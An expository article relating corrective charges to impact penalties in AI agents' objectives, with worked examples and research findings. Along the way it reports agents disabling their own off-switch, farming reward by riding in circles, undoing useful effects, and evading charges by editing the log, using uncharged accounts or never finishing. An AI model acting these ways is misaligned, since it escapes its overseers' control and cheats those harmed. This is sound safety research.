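# When charging an AI agent for harm is equivalent to building an impact penalty into its objective

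## Externalities, corrective charges and impact penalties

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and those actions can harm other people in ways the goal doesn't count. For example, an agent might collect data by sending requests to an online service with many other users. Each answered request is worth something to the agent, but each request also lengthens the queue and makes everyone else wait a little longer. Because its goal doesn't count this delay, the agent will keep sending requests until one more would be worth nothing to it, even though the later requests are worth less than the delay they cause.

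Someone outside the agent, such as the operator of the service, can charge the agent for the delay, or its designers can subtract a penalty for the delay from its objective. The charge comes from economics and the penalty from AI safety research, and researchers in the two fields initially measured different things.

### Externalities and the Pigouvian charge

Economists call the delay an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chose the action. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Arthur Pigou described the "heavy uncharged loss" that factory smoke inflicts on a town, and named taxes and bounties as the obvious tools a state could use to correct such effects. An external charge is a payment that someone outside the agent sets and collects, and that rises with the measured harm. It is a Pigouvian charge when its rate equals the marginal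 harm, the extra harm from one more unit of the activity.

CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, a section of an online textbook, works through a case with numbers. Banana plantations use a pesticide that pollutes fishing waters. Bananas sell for 400 dollars a ton, and the growers expand to 80,000 tons, where the last ton costs them exactly the 400 dollars it earns. But at 38,000 tons the next ton already costs 400 dollars in all: 295 to the growers and 105 to the fishermen. A tax of 105 dollars a ton leaves the growers with 295 from each sale, so they stop at 38,000. In symbols, let $C_p(Q)$ be the growers' cost of producing $Q$ tons, $C_e(Q)$ the cost to the fishermen and $P$ the price. Growers who face a tax $x$ produce up to the point where

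$$C_p'(Q) + x = P,$$

while the output that is best for both groups together, $Q^*$, satisfies $C_p'(Q^*) + C_e'(Q^*) = P$. The two coincide when $x = C_e'(Q^*)$. So the right rate is the marginal harm at the efficient output, which may be well below the marginal harm before anyone pays the tax.

The growers produce the same amount no matter who receives the money. CORE Econ shows that they would still choose 38,000 tons if they had to compensate the fishermen instead of paying the government. This matters when comparing a charge with an impact penalty, because nobody receives the penalty. The effect of a charge does depend on what is taxed. In Guadeloupe and Martinique, growers had alternatives to the real pesticide, chlordecone. A tax on chlordecone, unlike a tax on bananas, would have given them a reason to switch.

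In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) offered bargaining as an alternative to a charge. If bargaining cost nothing, a cattle-raiser and a farmer whose crops the cattle destroy would agree on the same herd size regardless of which of them the law made pay. In practice, finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the agreement often cost too much. A busy online service has many users who are mostly strangers to each other, so a charge seems more practical there.

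### A model of the agent

Researchers usually model an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which for the data-collecting agent consists of the length of the queue and the data still missing. The agent takes an action, such as sending three requests or none. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state.

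Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it arrives immediately and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. Fees and penalties are discounted in the same way, so a fee due next month weighs less than an equal penalty today. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In each state, an optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

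This leaves open how a real system chooses its actions. A planner has an explicit reward function and model of the world, which it uses to predict where each action would lead and take the best one, so a new term in the reward function changes its next decision. In other systems, a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and once training ends the policy can run without anything calculating a reward. Subtracting a penalty from the reward formula at that point has no effect until someone trains the system again.

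In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested planners that looked nine steps ahead with perfect models of small grid worlds, and a learner that had no model and acquired its policy over 6,000 episodes of trial and error. Today's language-model agents are trained, like the learner, and training doesn't guarantee that the finished model contains an objective that a designer could inspect and edit. Researchers have mostly looked for side effects in these agents at evaluation time, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes.

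### Impact penalties

An impact penalty is a term in an agent's reward or utility function that subtracts for the agent's effects on the world beyond its task. The case for a general penalty is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that must move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer could penalise breaking the vase, but would also have to anticipate damage to the electrical sockets, the walls and anything else in the room. They therefore consider penalising change to the environment in general.

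Most later proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state of the world, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state the designers compare it with. The function $d$ measures the deviation between the two states, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. Because the penalty is subtracted from the reward and is not an outright ban, a large enough task reward can outweigh it. For example, an agent will still break eggs when it needs them for an omelette, but it will go around a vase when crossing a room.

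Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is about which states the agent can still get to. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor for distance. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. If the world is now in state $x$, the baseline is state $b$ and there are $n$ states in all, it comes to

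$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big).$$

In a world of ten states with $\gamma_r = 1$, an action that makes two otherwise reachable states permanently unreachable, and changes nothing else, scores 0.2. Gains in reachability do not affect the score. Averaging over states improves on a cruder measure based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, which gave the same score to breaking one vase as to breaking a hundred.

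Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to score on each of them, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

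The agent's reward becomes $R(s,a) - \lambda\, \text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$, where $\lambda$ is again a weight. The scale can be the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues use the absolute value so that an increase in the agent's ability counts as impact just as a decrease does. They had shutdown in mind. An agent that avoids being switched off can do more afterwards than one that is off, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalize it for avoiding shutdown.

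### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measure. The simplest baseline is the initial state, which is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish. Under the initial-state baseline, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, and the penalty applied regardless of who caused it. In the shared service, the requests that other people send during the day would also count as deviation, giving the agent a reason to block them.

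The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Other people's actions affect both the baseline and the actual world, so they cancel out of the comparison. But this baseline can lead the agent to offset, or undo, its own useful effects. In another of the toy worlds, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

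With the stepwise-inaction baseline, designers compare the present with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the smashed vase is already part of the baseline by the time it smashes. The usual fix is to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the futures. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, the trained agent compared only one step ahead, and it disabled its own off-switch despite the penalty.

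Even with the simulated futures, the penalty can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to close it. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that neither baseline distinguishes desirable offsetting, such as closing the door, from undesirable offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt. They add that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety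 for an agent driving a car on a highway.

A charge for delay also needs a baseline, though economists seldom use the word. The natural choice is the inaction baseline, which is how long other users would have waited without the agent's requests.

### Impact and harm

Relative reachability measures how far the agent has narrowed what can still happen, and attainable utility preservation measures how far the agent's own power has changed. A Pigouvian charge measures what other people lost. An impact penalty can therefore miss a harm or count a change that harms nobody. Suppose the data-collecting agent sends a burst of requests at noon, which delays every other user by an hour, and the queue has cleared by one o'clock. If the state records only the queue, every state remains reachable throughout, so relative reachability without discounting scores the burst at zero despite the delay. Now suppose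 the agent saves copies of the answers so that it can do later jobs faster. Nobody loses anything, but attainable utility preservation will count the gain in ability as impact.

The experiments of Turner and colleagues include a case of the second kind, with no third party involved. When the weight $\lambda$ was above 1, their trained agent never reached the goal. Reaching it would have ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty exceeded the reward for success.

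Amodei and colleagues had made the connection in 2016, when they wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need ..." An agent can use this proxy without knowing what other people value, which is a real advantage. The proxy works to the extent that the world is already arranged to suit people and most disturbances make it worse. But Lindner and colleagues argue that impact can also be neutral or positive, and that existing impact measures still need some notion of an effect's value for the agent to behave well.

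Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up the 2016 remark and put other people's prospects into the reward directly. When the agent finishes in a state $s'$, its reward includes the extra term

$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} \mathsf{P}(V)\, V(s'),$$

in which each $V$ is a possible account of how well others can do from $s'$ and $\mathsf{P}(V)$ is its probability. They call $\alpha_2$ a "caring coefficient". One variant replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state, so that the agent loses by leaving others worse off and gains nothing by leaving them better off. That is a charge without Pigou's bounty. It also uses the initial-state baseline, so losses that the agent did not cause can count against it.

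*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers, and the agent loses 50 if it builds a fence. An agent that gives Alice no weight tramples the flowers. With a coefficient of 1 on her loss, the agent counts it exactly as it counts its own, as it would under a Pigouvian charge, and walks round the flowers. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 to spare her 20 by building the fence, which makes a third party, Bob, take the long way round too.

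Terms like these are in substance charges for harm, although they are part of the agent's reward. In *LOPT* (2023), a central "Tax Planner" learns a tax or allowance for each of several learning agents and applies it by changing their rewards. But a fee for delay and a penalty on attainable utility will usually produce different behaviour because they charge for different things, not because one is outside the agent and the other inside.

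If a charge and a penalty both apply to the delay that other users suffer, and each action lowers the agent's objective by the same amount under either, the agent ranks its actions the same way under either. For this to hold and produce the result that people want, the charge must first affect the agent's objective. A fee that drains an account does nothing if the objective does not fall with the balance. The rate, converted from money into the units of the agent's objective, must equal the marginal harm. The meter, meaning the log, sensor or auditor's finding that produces the number to charge for, must cover all the delay and not just the part that is easy to record. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports warnings from the tax literature about both the rate and the meter's coverage: corrective taxes fail when social costs are hard to estimate, or when the state cannot take account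 of everything that affects the expected harm. The meter must also be secure, since an agent that can edit the log can lower its bill without reducing the delay. Finally, the agent must not be able to avoid the charge by other means, such as sending the same requests through an account that nobody charges.

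## Testing whether a charge and a penalty produce the same behaviour

A charge and a penalty are easiest to compare when both appear as amounts subtracted from the same task reward. Let $r(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. An agent with an impact penalty maximises the discounted sum of

$$r(s,a,s') - \beta\, d(s,a,s'),$$

where $d$ is the measured impact and $\beta$ its weight, as before. A charged agent maximises the discounted sum of

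$$r(s,a,s') - \kappa\,\tau\, m(s,a,s').$$

Here $m$ is the meter reading and $\tau$ is the rate per unit, so $\tau m$ is the bill. The agent's price sensitivity, $\kappa$, is how much its objective falls when it pays one unit of money.

The charge and the penalty are equivalent if $\beta d = \kappa\tau m$ on every transition the agent can reach. Each policy then has the same expected return under the charge as under the penalty, so the same policies are best under both.

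### The base example

Suppose the data-collecting agent sends an average of $q$ requests an hour to the shared service, so $q$ can be a fraction. Each hour starts with an empty queue and new data to collect. The requests are worth $12q - q^2$ dollars to the agent, and each one costs other users 4 dollars' worth of waiting.

| Requests an hour | Value to the agent | Harm to others | Net social value |
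|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

One more request adds $12 - 2q$ to the agent's value. An agent that ignores the delay keeps making requests until this reaches zero, at $q = 6$, where net social value is 12. If the operator charges 4 dollars a request, and the agent's objective falls by 1 for each dollar it pays, the agent stops where $12 - 2q = 4$, at $q = 4$, and net social value rises to 16. A penalty equal to the harm also subtracts $4q$ from the objective, so the agent again stops at $q = 4$. With either the charge or the penalty, the agent's objective is the last column of the table.

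More generally, an agent facing a charge of $\tau$ per request sends $6 - \tau/2$ requests. Each request here does the same harm, so the charge matches both the harm of the last request and the total harm. When harm per request rises with congestion, a single rate can match the harm of the last request without matching the total, which is a problem for whoever sets the rate.

### Which transitions have to match

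*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a transition reachable if it lies on some possible path from a starting state, even if the agent never makes it. Suppose the service's log records at most four requests an hour. At $q = 4$ the charge and the penalty are both 16, and the penalised agent sends four requests. The charged agent sends six, because it is still charged only 16 and is left with 20 instead of 16. Comparing the charge and the penalty only at four requests would miss this difference.

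The charge and the penalty may differ in any way on transitions that cannot happen. If the agent has no permission to delete other users' accounts, it doesn't matter that the penalty covers deletion and the charge doesn't.

When an action can lead to several outcomes, the charge only has to match the penalty on average. Skalse and colleagues show that redistributing reward among the possible next states doesn't change the best policy, as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. The operator could therefore inspect one request in ten at random and charge 40 dollars for each inspected request. An agent that maximises expected return would treat this as a charge of 4 dollars per request, but a risk-averse agent would not.

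### Differences that leave the best policy unchanged

The two terms can also differ on reachable transitions without changing the best policy. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about which differences never change it. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which this went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly.

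The theorem uses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state. A charge and a penalty have the same best policies if, on every reachable transition,

$$\beta d(s,a,s') - \kappa\tau m(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Late billing is an example. Suppose the penalised agent loses 4 when it sends a request, while the operator bills the charged agent an hour later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, a bill of 4 counts as only 3.6 when the agent decides, so it sends 4.2 requests instead of 4. If the operator adds interest and bills $4/0.9$, or about 4.44, the bill counts as exactly 4 and the agent sends 4 requests again. The potential here is the amount outstanding, which is 4.44 times the number of requests not yet billed.

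To see why such differences are harmless, add them up along a path, discounting each step:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later state, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. If $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, while $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. An agent also cannot gain by going in circles, even if some steps of the circle add a positive amount.

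If the task can end, another condition has to replace the vanishing term. The usual one, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ (2017), is that the potential equals zero in every final state. The operator can meet it by collecting the whole outstanding bill when the agent finishes. Otherwise the last hour's requests are free and the agent sends six of them. Similarly, a flat subscription fee of 1 dollar an hour doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that runs forever, but if the fee stops when the agent finishes, the agent has a reason to finish early. To remove that reason, the operator would have to collect 10 dollars in the final hour, which is the value of that hour's fee and all later ones at a discount factor of 0.9.

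The condition applies to the gap between the charge and the penalty. A corrective charge must not have this form, or it would correct nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates this with Pigou's network, where traffic chooses between a link that always costs 1 and a link that costs $x$ when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second link and the average cost is 1. A toll of $x$ on that link doubles its cost to each user. Half the traffic then moves to the other link, and the average cost, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75.

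### When the condition is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, although rescaling the whole reward is. In a particular environment, many other differences may leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the agent can send only whole requests. The fourth request is worth 5 to it and the fifth is worth 3, so any charge between 3 and 5 dollars per request makes it send four. A charge of 3.50 then produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 4, although no potential accounts for the difference. But if the value of the fifth request rises to 3.70, the charged agent sends it and the penalised agent doesn't.

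This suggests two tests. A designer with a complete model of a fixed environment can solve for the best actions under the charge and under the penalty, and compare them. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that pass this test in a given environment. A designer who expects the environment to change should use the stronger test, which requires the difference between the charge and the penalty to have the potential form.

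In a small model, the stronger condition is a set of linear equations. Each reachable transition gives one equation, with the gap between the two terms on one side and the unknown values $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s')$ on the other. If the equations have a solution that is zero in any final state, the charge and the penalty produce the same behaviour. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state but have different gaps, no solution exists, because the potential form gives both actions the same gap. The condition therefore fails in the example with the charge of 3.50, where the gap is 0.50 for one request and 2 for four requests, although the next hour starts in the same state after either.

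### Why the meter belongs in the state

The theorem applies only if the state includes everything the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma works through several cases. If the potential depends only on a fixed schedule, adding the time to the state is enough. If it depends on the agent's changing value estimates or on its training data, the theorem applies only to a much larger process that includes them, and it no longer guarantees anything about the original environment.

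The same issue arises when the agent can alter the meter, for example by editing the log so that it stops recording requests. Two hours that start with the same empty queue can then lead to different bills, depending on whether the log still works. If the state leaves out the log, the charge is not a function of the state and the action, so the comparison is not well defined. If the state includes the log, states with an edited log are reachable, so the test applies to them too. The charge and the penalty fail the test in those states when the penalty measures the true delay. With the log off, sending no requests and sending six lead to the same next state, but the gap between the charge and the penalty is 0 in the first case and 24 in the second.

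Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the best policy, not how training gets there. For simple learners that keep a table of values, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting with different initial estimates. Neural networks are less predictable. Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant is irrelevant. When a charge and a penalty differ by a potential, it's therefore worth comparing the trained agents as well as the formulas.

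### Taxed agents and altruistic agents

When several agents share the service, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The usual way to predict their behaviour is to look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Garrido-Merchán reports that Devlin and Kudenko proved a version of the theorem for this case in 2011. In their version, potential-based terms leave the set of equilibria unchanged, although they can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

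For one large class of games, charging every agent is equivalent to making every agent care about the rest. In a congestion game, each player chooses some resources, such as servers or roads, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, compare two kinds of player. If $x$ players use a resource that costs each of them $c(x)$, a taxed player bears

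$$c(x) + (\rho - 1)(x-1)\big[c(x) - c(x-1)\big]$$

for using it. The bracket is the extra cost that one player's presence imposes on each of the other $x - 1$ players. An altruistic player pays no tax but minimises $(2-\rho)C_i + (\rho-1)C$, where $C_i$ is its own cost and $C$ is everyone's total. Kleer and Schäfer prove that for any $\rho$ between 1 and 2, the two kinds of player have exactly the same equilibria. At $\rho = 1$ there is neither tax nor altruism. At $\rho = 2$ the tax is the full harm to others, and the altruist minimises the total cost.

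The proof compares what an altruist and a taxed player each save by leaving a resource. At $\rho = 2$, an altruist counts the fall in the total cost on that resource, from $x\,c(x)$ to $(x-1)\,c(x-1)$. This difference equals $c(x) + (x-1)[c(x) - c(x-1)]$, which is the player's own cost plus the tax. The same rearrangement works for joining a resource, and for smaller values of $\rho$.

For example, suppose three agents share a server where each waits as many minutes as there are agents using it, so each waits 3 minutes. The wait on a second server is always 4 minutes. A selfish agent stays, because 3 is less than 4. A taxed agent is also charged for the minute it adds to each of the other two agents' waits, so it bears $3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ and leaves. An altruist leaves because the total wait falls from 9 minutes to 8. Any switch saves a taxed agent and an altruist the same amount, so if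 agents switch one at a time, both kinds would have the same improving moves at each step.

Even when a charge and a penalty produce the same equilibria, agents can settle in a bad one. Kleer and Schäfer study games in which costs rise linearly with the number of users. Without a tax, the worst equilibrium can cost up to 2.5 times as much as the best possible arrangement. With the full tax, the best arrangement is an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium can cost up to 3 times as much, even without counting the tax payments. The same is true under full altruism. The lemma assumes that all players pay or care to the same degree, so it doesn't cover a population in which only some agents respond to tolls.

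### Charging an agent for the difference it makes

Another way to work out an agent's harm is to compare how well the others do with it and without it. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, is based on this comparison. Each participant reports how much it values each possible outcome. The organiser chooses the outcome $o^*$ with the highest total value, and charges participant $i$

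$$t_i = \max_{o} \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(o) - \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(o^*).$$

The first term is the best the others could do if participant $i$ were absent. The second is what they get with $i$ present.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items and three bidders. The first bidder values item A at 6, the second values item B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the third would get the pair, and the total value to the other two bidders would be 9. With the first bidder present, that total is 5. The first bidder therefore pays the difference, 4, and keeps a surplus of 2.

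Researchers who train teams of agents use nearly the same formula as a reward. If $u(a)$ is the team's return from the joint action $a$, the difference reward of agent $i$ is

$$D_i(a) = u(a) - u(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

the team's return minus what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ while the others did the same as before. Garrido-Merchán takes absence as the default action and identifies the difference reward with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment. The first bidder's surplus of 2 is indeed the total value with it, 11, minus the total without it, 9.

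The amounts agree only if the others can change their allocation once the agent is removed. If the second bidder keeps item B and item A goes unused, the total without the first bidder is 5, and the first bidder's difference reward is 6 instead of 2. This changes how much the first bidder pays but not what it chooses, because in both versions the subtracted amount does not depend on its actions.

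In the base example, suppose the other users would get a value of $H$ an hour without the agent. With the agent they get $H - 4q$, so the payment is the difference, $4q$, which equals the Pigouvian charge. The inaction baseline here is the case where the agent is absent.

### Counting other people's rewards as one's own

Alamdari and colleagues have a version of their considerate agent for the case where others are active at the same time. The agent's reward is

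$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j \mathsf{P}(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s'),$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward and $r^{(i)}_j$ is one possible account of what agent $i$ receives, with probability $\mathsf{P}(r_{ij})$. In other words, the agent adds everyone else's expected reward to its own, weighted by the caring coefficients.

This matches a Pigouvian charge when all the weights equal one. Other people's reward is what they would have had if the agent had done nothing, minus the harm it does them. The agent can't influence the first part, so adding their reward ranks its actions the same way as subtracting the harm. In the base example, an agent that puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the other users sends $q = 6 - 2\alpha$ requests. With a weight of 0.5 it sends five, as it would under a charge of 2 dollars, and with a weight of 1 it sends four. A weight of one matches the Pigouvian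 charge only if everyone's reward is in the same units. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards can have very different scales, and that suitable weights may be hard to find.

One test of the formula used a small grid world where two agents each have to build a box and share the only key to the factory. The second agent followed a fixed policy while the first learned. With a weight below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key and the second never finished, for rewards of −24 and −123. With a weight between 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90, for a joint total of −58. With a weight above 1, it let the second agent go first, which moved a further 8 from its own reward to the second agent's and left the total at −58. Weights of 0.02 and 0.9 produce the same behaviour because the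 agent has only a few options and they are far apart. With finer choices, like the number of requests in the base example, each weight gives a different result.

When the other agents arrive only after the first agent has finished, the first agent receives the extra term at the end of the task. If the term is negative, the agent can avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and the agent can end the task from any state. A charge due only on completion would give an agent the same reason to delay.

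### A learned tax

In these examples someone already knows the harm. The tax planner in *LOPT*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, has to find the right tax by trial and error. It sees the state and everyone's actions, and its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. For each agent it sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ on the agent's reward and a share $\delta_i$ of the common pool, so that the agent's reward changes by

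$$-\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

An extra term in training pushes the planner to pay out about as much as it collects.

*LOPT* reports experiments in two games. In Escape Room, an agent earns 10 for going through a door if enough others are pulling a lever, and loses 1 for other moves. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull the lever. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. Agents using the planner reached the optimum in both games, in a single step. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward each other, came close but was less stable.

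In the other game, Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody clears waste from the water, and clearing waste earns nothing. With two agents, the planner achieved near-optimal totals on 7-by-7 and 10-by-10 maps, while LIO failed to learn an efficient policy on either. With five agents on a larger map, the planner outperformed a standard learning algorithm called PPO and two methods that reward agents for attending to each other. In one five-agent run, two agents only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, one mostly cleaned and received a large allowance, and the other two did some of both.

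These results show that a tax delivered as reward can make selfish learners cooperate. They are weaker evidence that the learned tax equals the harm, because the theorem linking the planner to the best Pigouvian tax leaves out the agents' influence on each other and is stated only as a "qualitative" equivalence.

The definition of the ideal tax as the whole loss in total welfare caused by an agent's action also has two problems. The printed formula adds this loss to the agent's reward, but a tax should be subtracted. Even with the sign corrected, the loss includes the agent's own reward, which the agent already counts. In the base example, such a tax would be 16 minus net social value, and the agent would do best by sending five requests instead of four. The experiments don't depend on this definition, since the planner learned whatever rates raised the total reward.

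### Agents whose goals nobody knows

To build in a penalty, designers need access to the agent's objective. Someone who runs a service for other people's agents usually doesn't have it. A Pigouvian charge needs no such access, but the authority that sets it has to know the harm. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to obtain this information from the agents themselves. (This is Kee Siong Ng, not the Andrew Ng of the 1999 theorem.)

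At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism chooses the joint action with the highest total reported value and charges each agent a payment. An agent's utility for the step is its reward minus its payment. The organiser doesn't need to see the agents' goals or algorithms, and the agents can plan over different lengths of time.

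Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting its true valuation if all the others do too. This is weaker than the usual guarantee for such mechanisms, which holds no matter what the others report. The proof also assumes that the agents fully know their environment and consider future payments when they report.

The wrong agent can be chosen when agents make different assumptions about whether to subtract the payment from the value they report. Two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that leads to a treasure, and only one can go in. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first goes in, pays 90 and gains 10. But suppose the first agent anticipates the payment of 90 and reports only its expected gain of 10, while the second still reports 90. The mechanism then sends in the second agent, which pays 10 and gains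 80, even though the first values the treasure more.

The payments also cover only harm to participants who report. If the other users of the shared service have no agents in the mechanism, the payments do not include their waiting time. The framework of Ng and colleagues allows a common resource to take part as an "agent" that has no actions but loses reward as others use the resource up. For the shared service, somebody would still have to estimate those losses, which is the same task as setting a charge.

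### Who receives the money

An agent can behave identically under a charge and a penalty while the people around it end up with very different amounts of money. At four requests an hour in the base example, the possibilities include these:

| Arrangement | Agent's owner | Other users | Service operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | 32 | −16 | 0 |
| Charge that the operator keeps | 16 | −16 | 16 |
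| Charge that goes to the other users | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 16 in every row. With a penalty, the agent's objective falls by exactly the amount of the other users' losses, but those users still bear the losses and the owner keeps the full value of the data. With a charge, the owner pays 16, but the other users are no better off unless someone passes the money on to them. Neither the matching condition nor the policy-invariance theorem is a reason to prefer one row over another.

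Where the money goes affects behaviour if some of it returns to the agent that paid. If the agent gets back half of what it pays, a charge of 4 dollars works like a charge of 2, and the agent sends five requests. A scheme like *LOPT*, which shares out a common pool, has to allow for this. Compensation can also change what the recipients do. If users receive 4 dollars for every request that delays them, some may join the queue just to collect the money.

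Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the payments in and out need not balance. In the auction with three bidders, the organiser is left with 7, but in a trade it can lose money. Ng and colleagues consider a version in which neither side pays anything if no trade takes place. If the buyer values the good at 10 and the seller values it at 6, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10, so the organiser loses 4.

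## Checking that the agent counts the charge or the penalty as a cost

The charged agent in the base example stops at four requests an hour because its price sensitivity, $\kappa$, is 1. The operator billing the agent usually cannot see $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the agent's objective falls by only 0.5 per dollar, so a charge of 4 dollars counts as 2 in its decision. The agent then stops where $12 - 2q = 2$, at five requests, and net social value is 15 instead of 16. If $\kappa$ is 1.5, the charge counts as 6, the agent stops at three requests, and net social value is again 15.

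An operator who knows the sensitivity can correct for it by charging $4/\kappa$ dollars, which is 8 dollars for the agent with a sensitivity of 0.5. If agents differ in sensitivity, the right charge for one will be wrong for another. If an agent's sensitivity is zero, no charge will work.

### Agents that cannot pay

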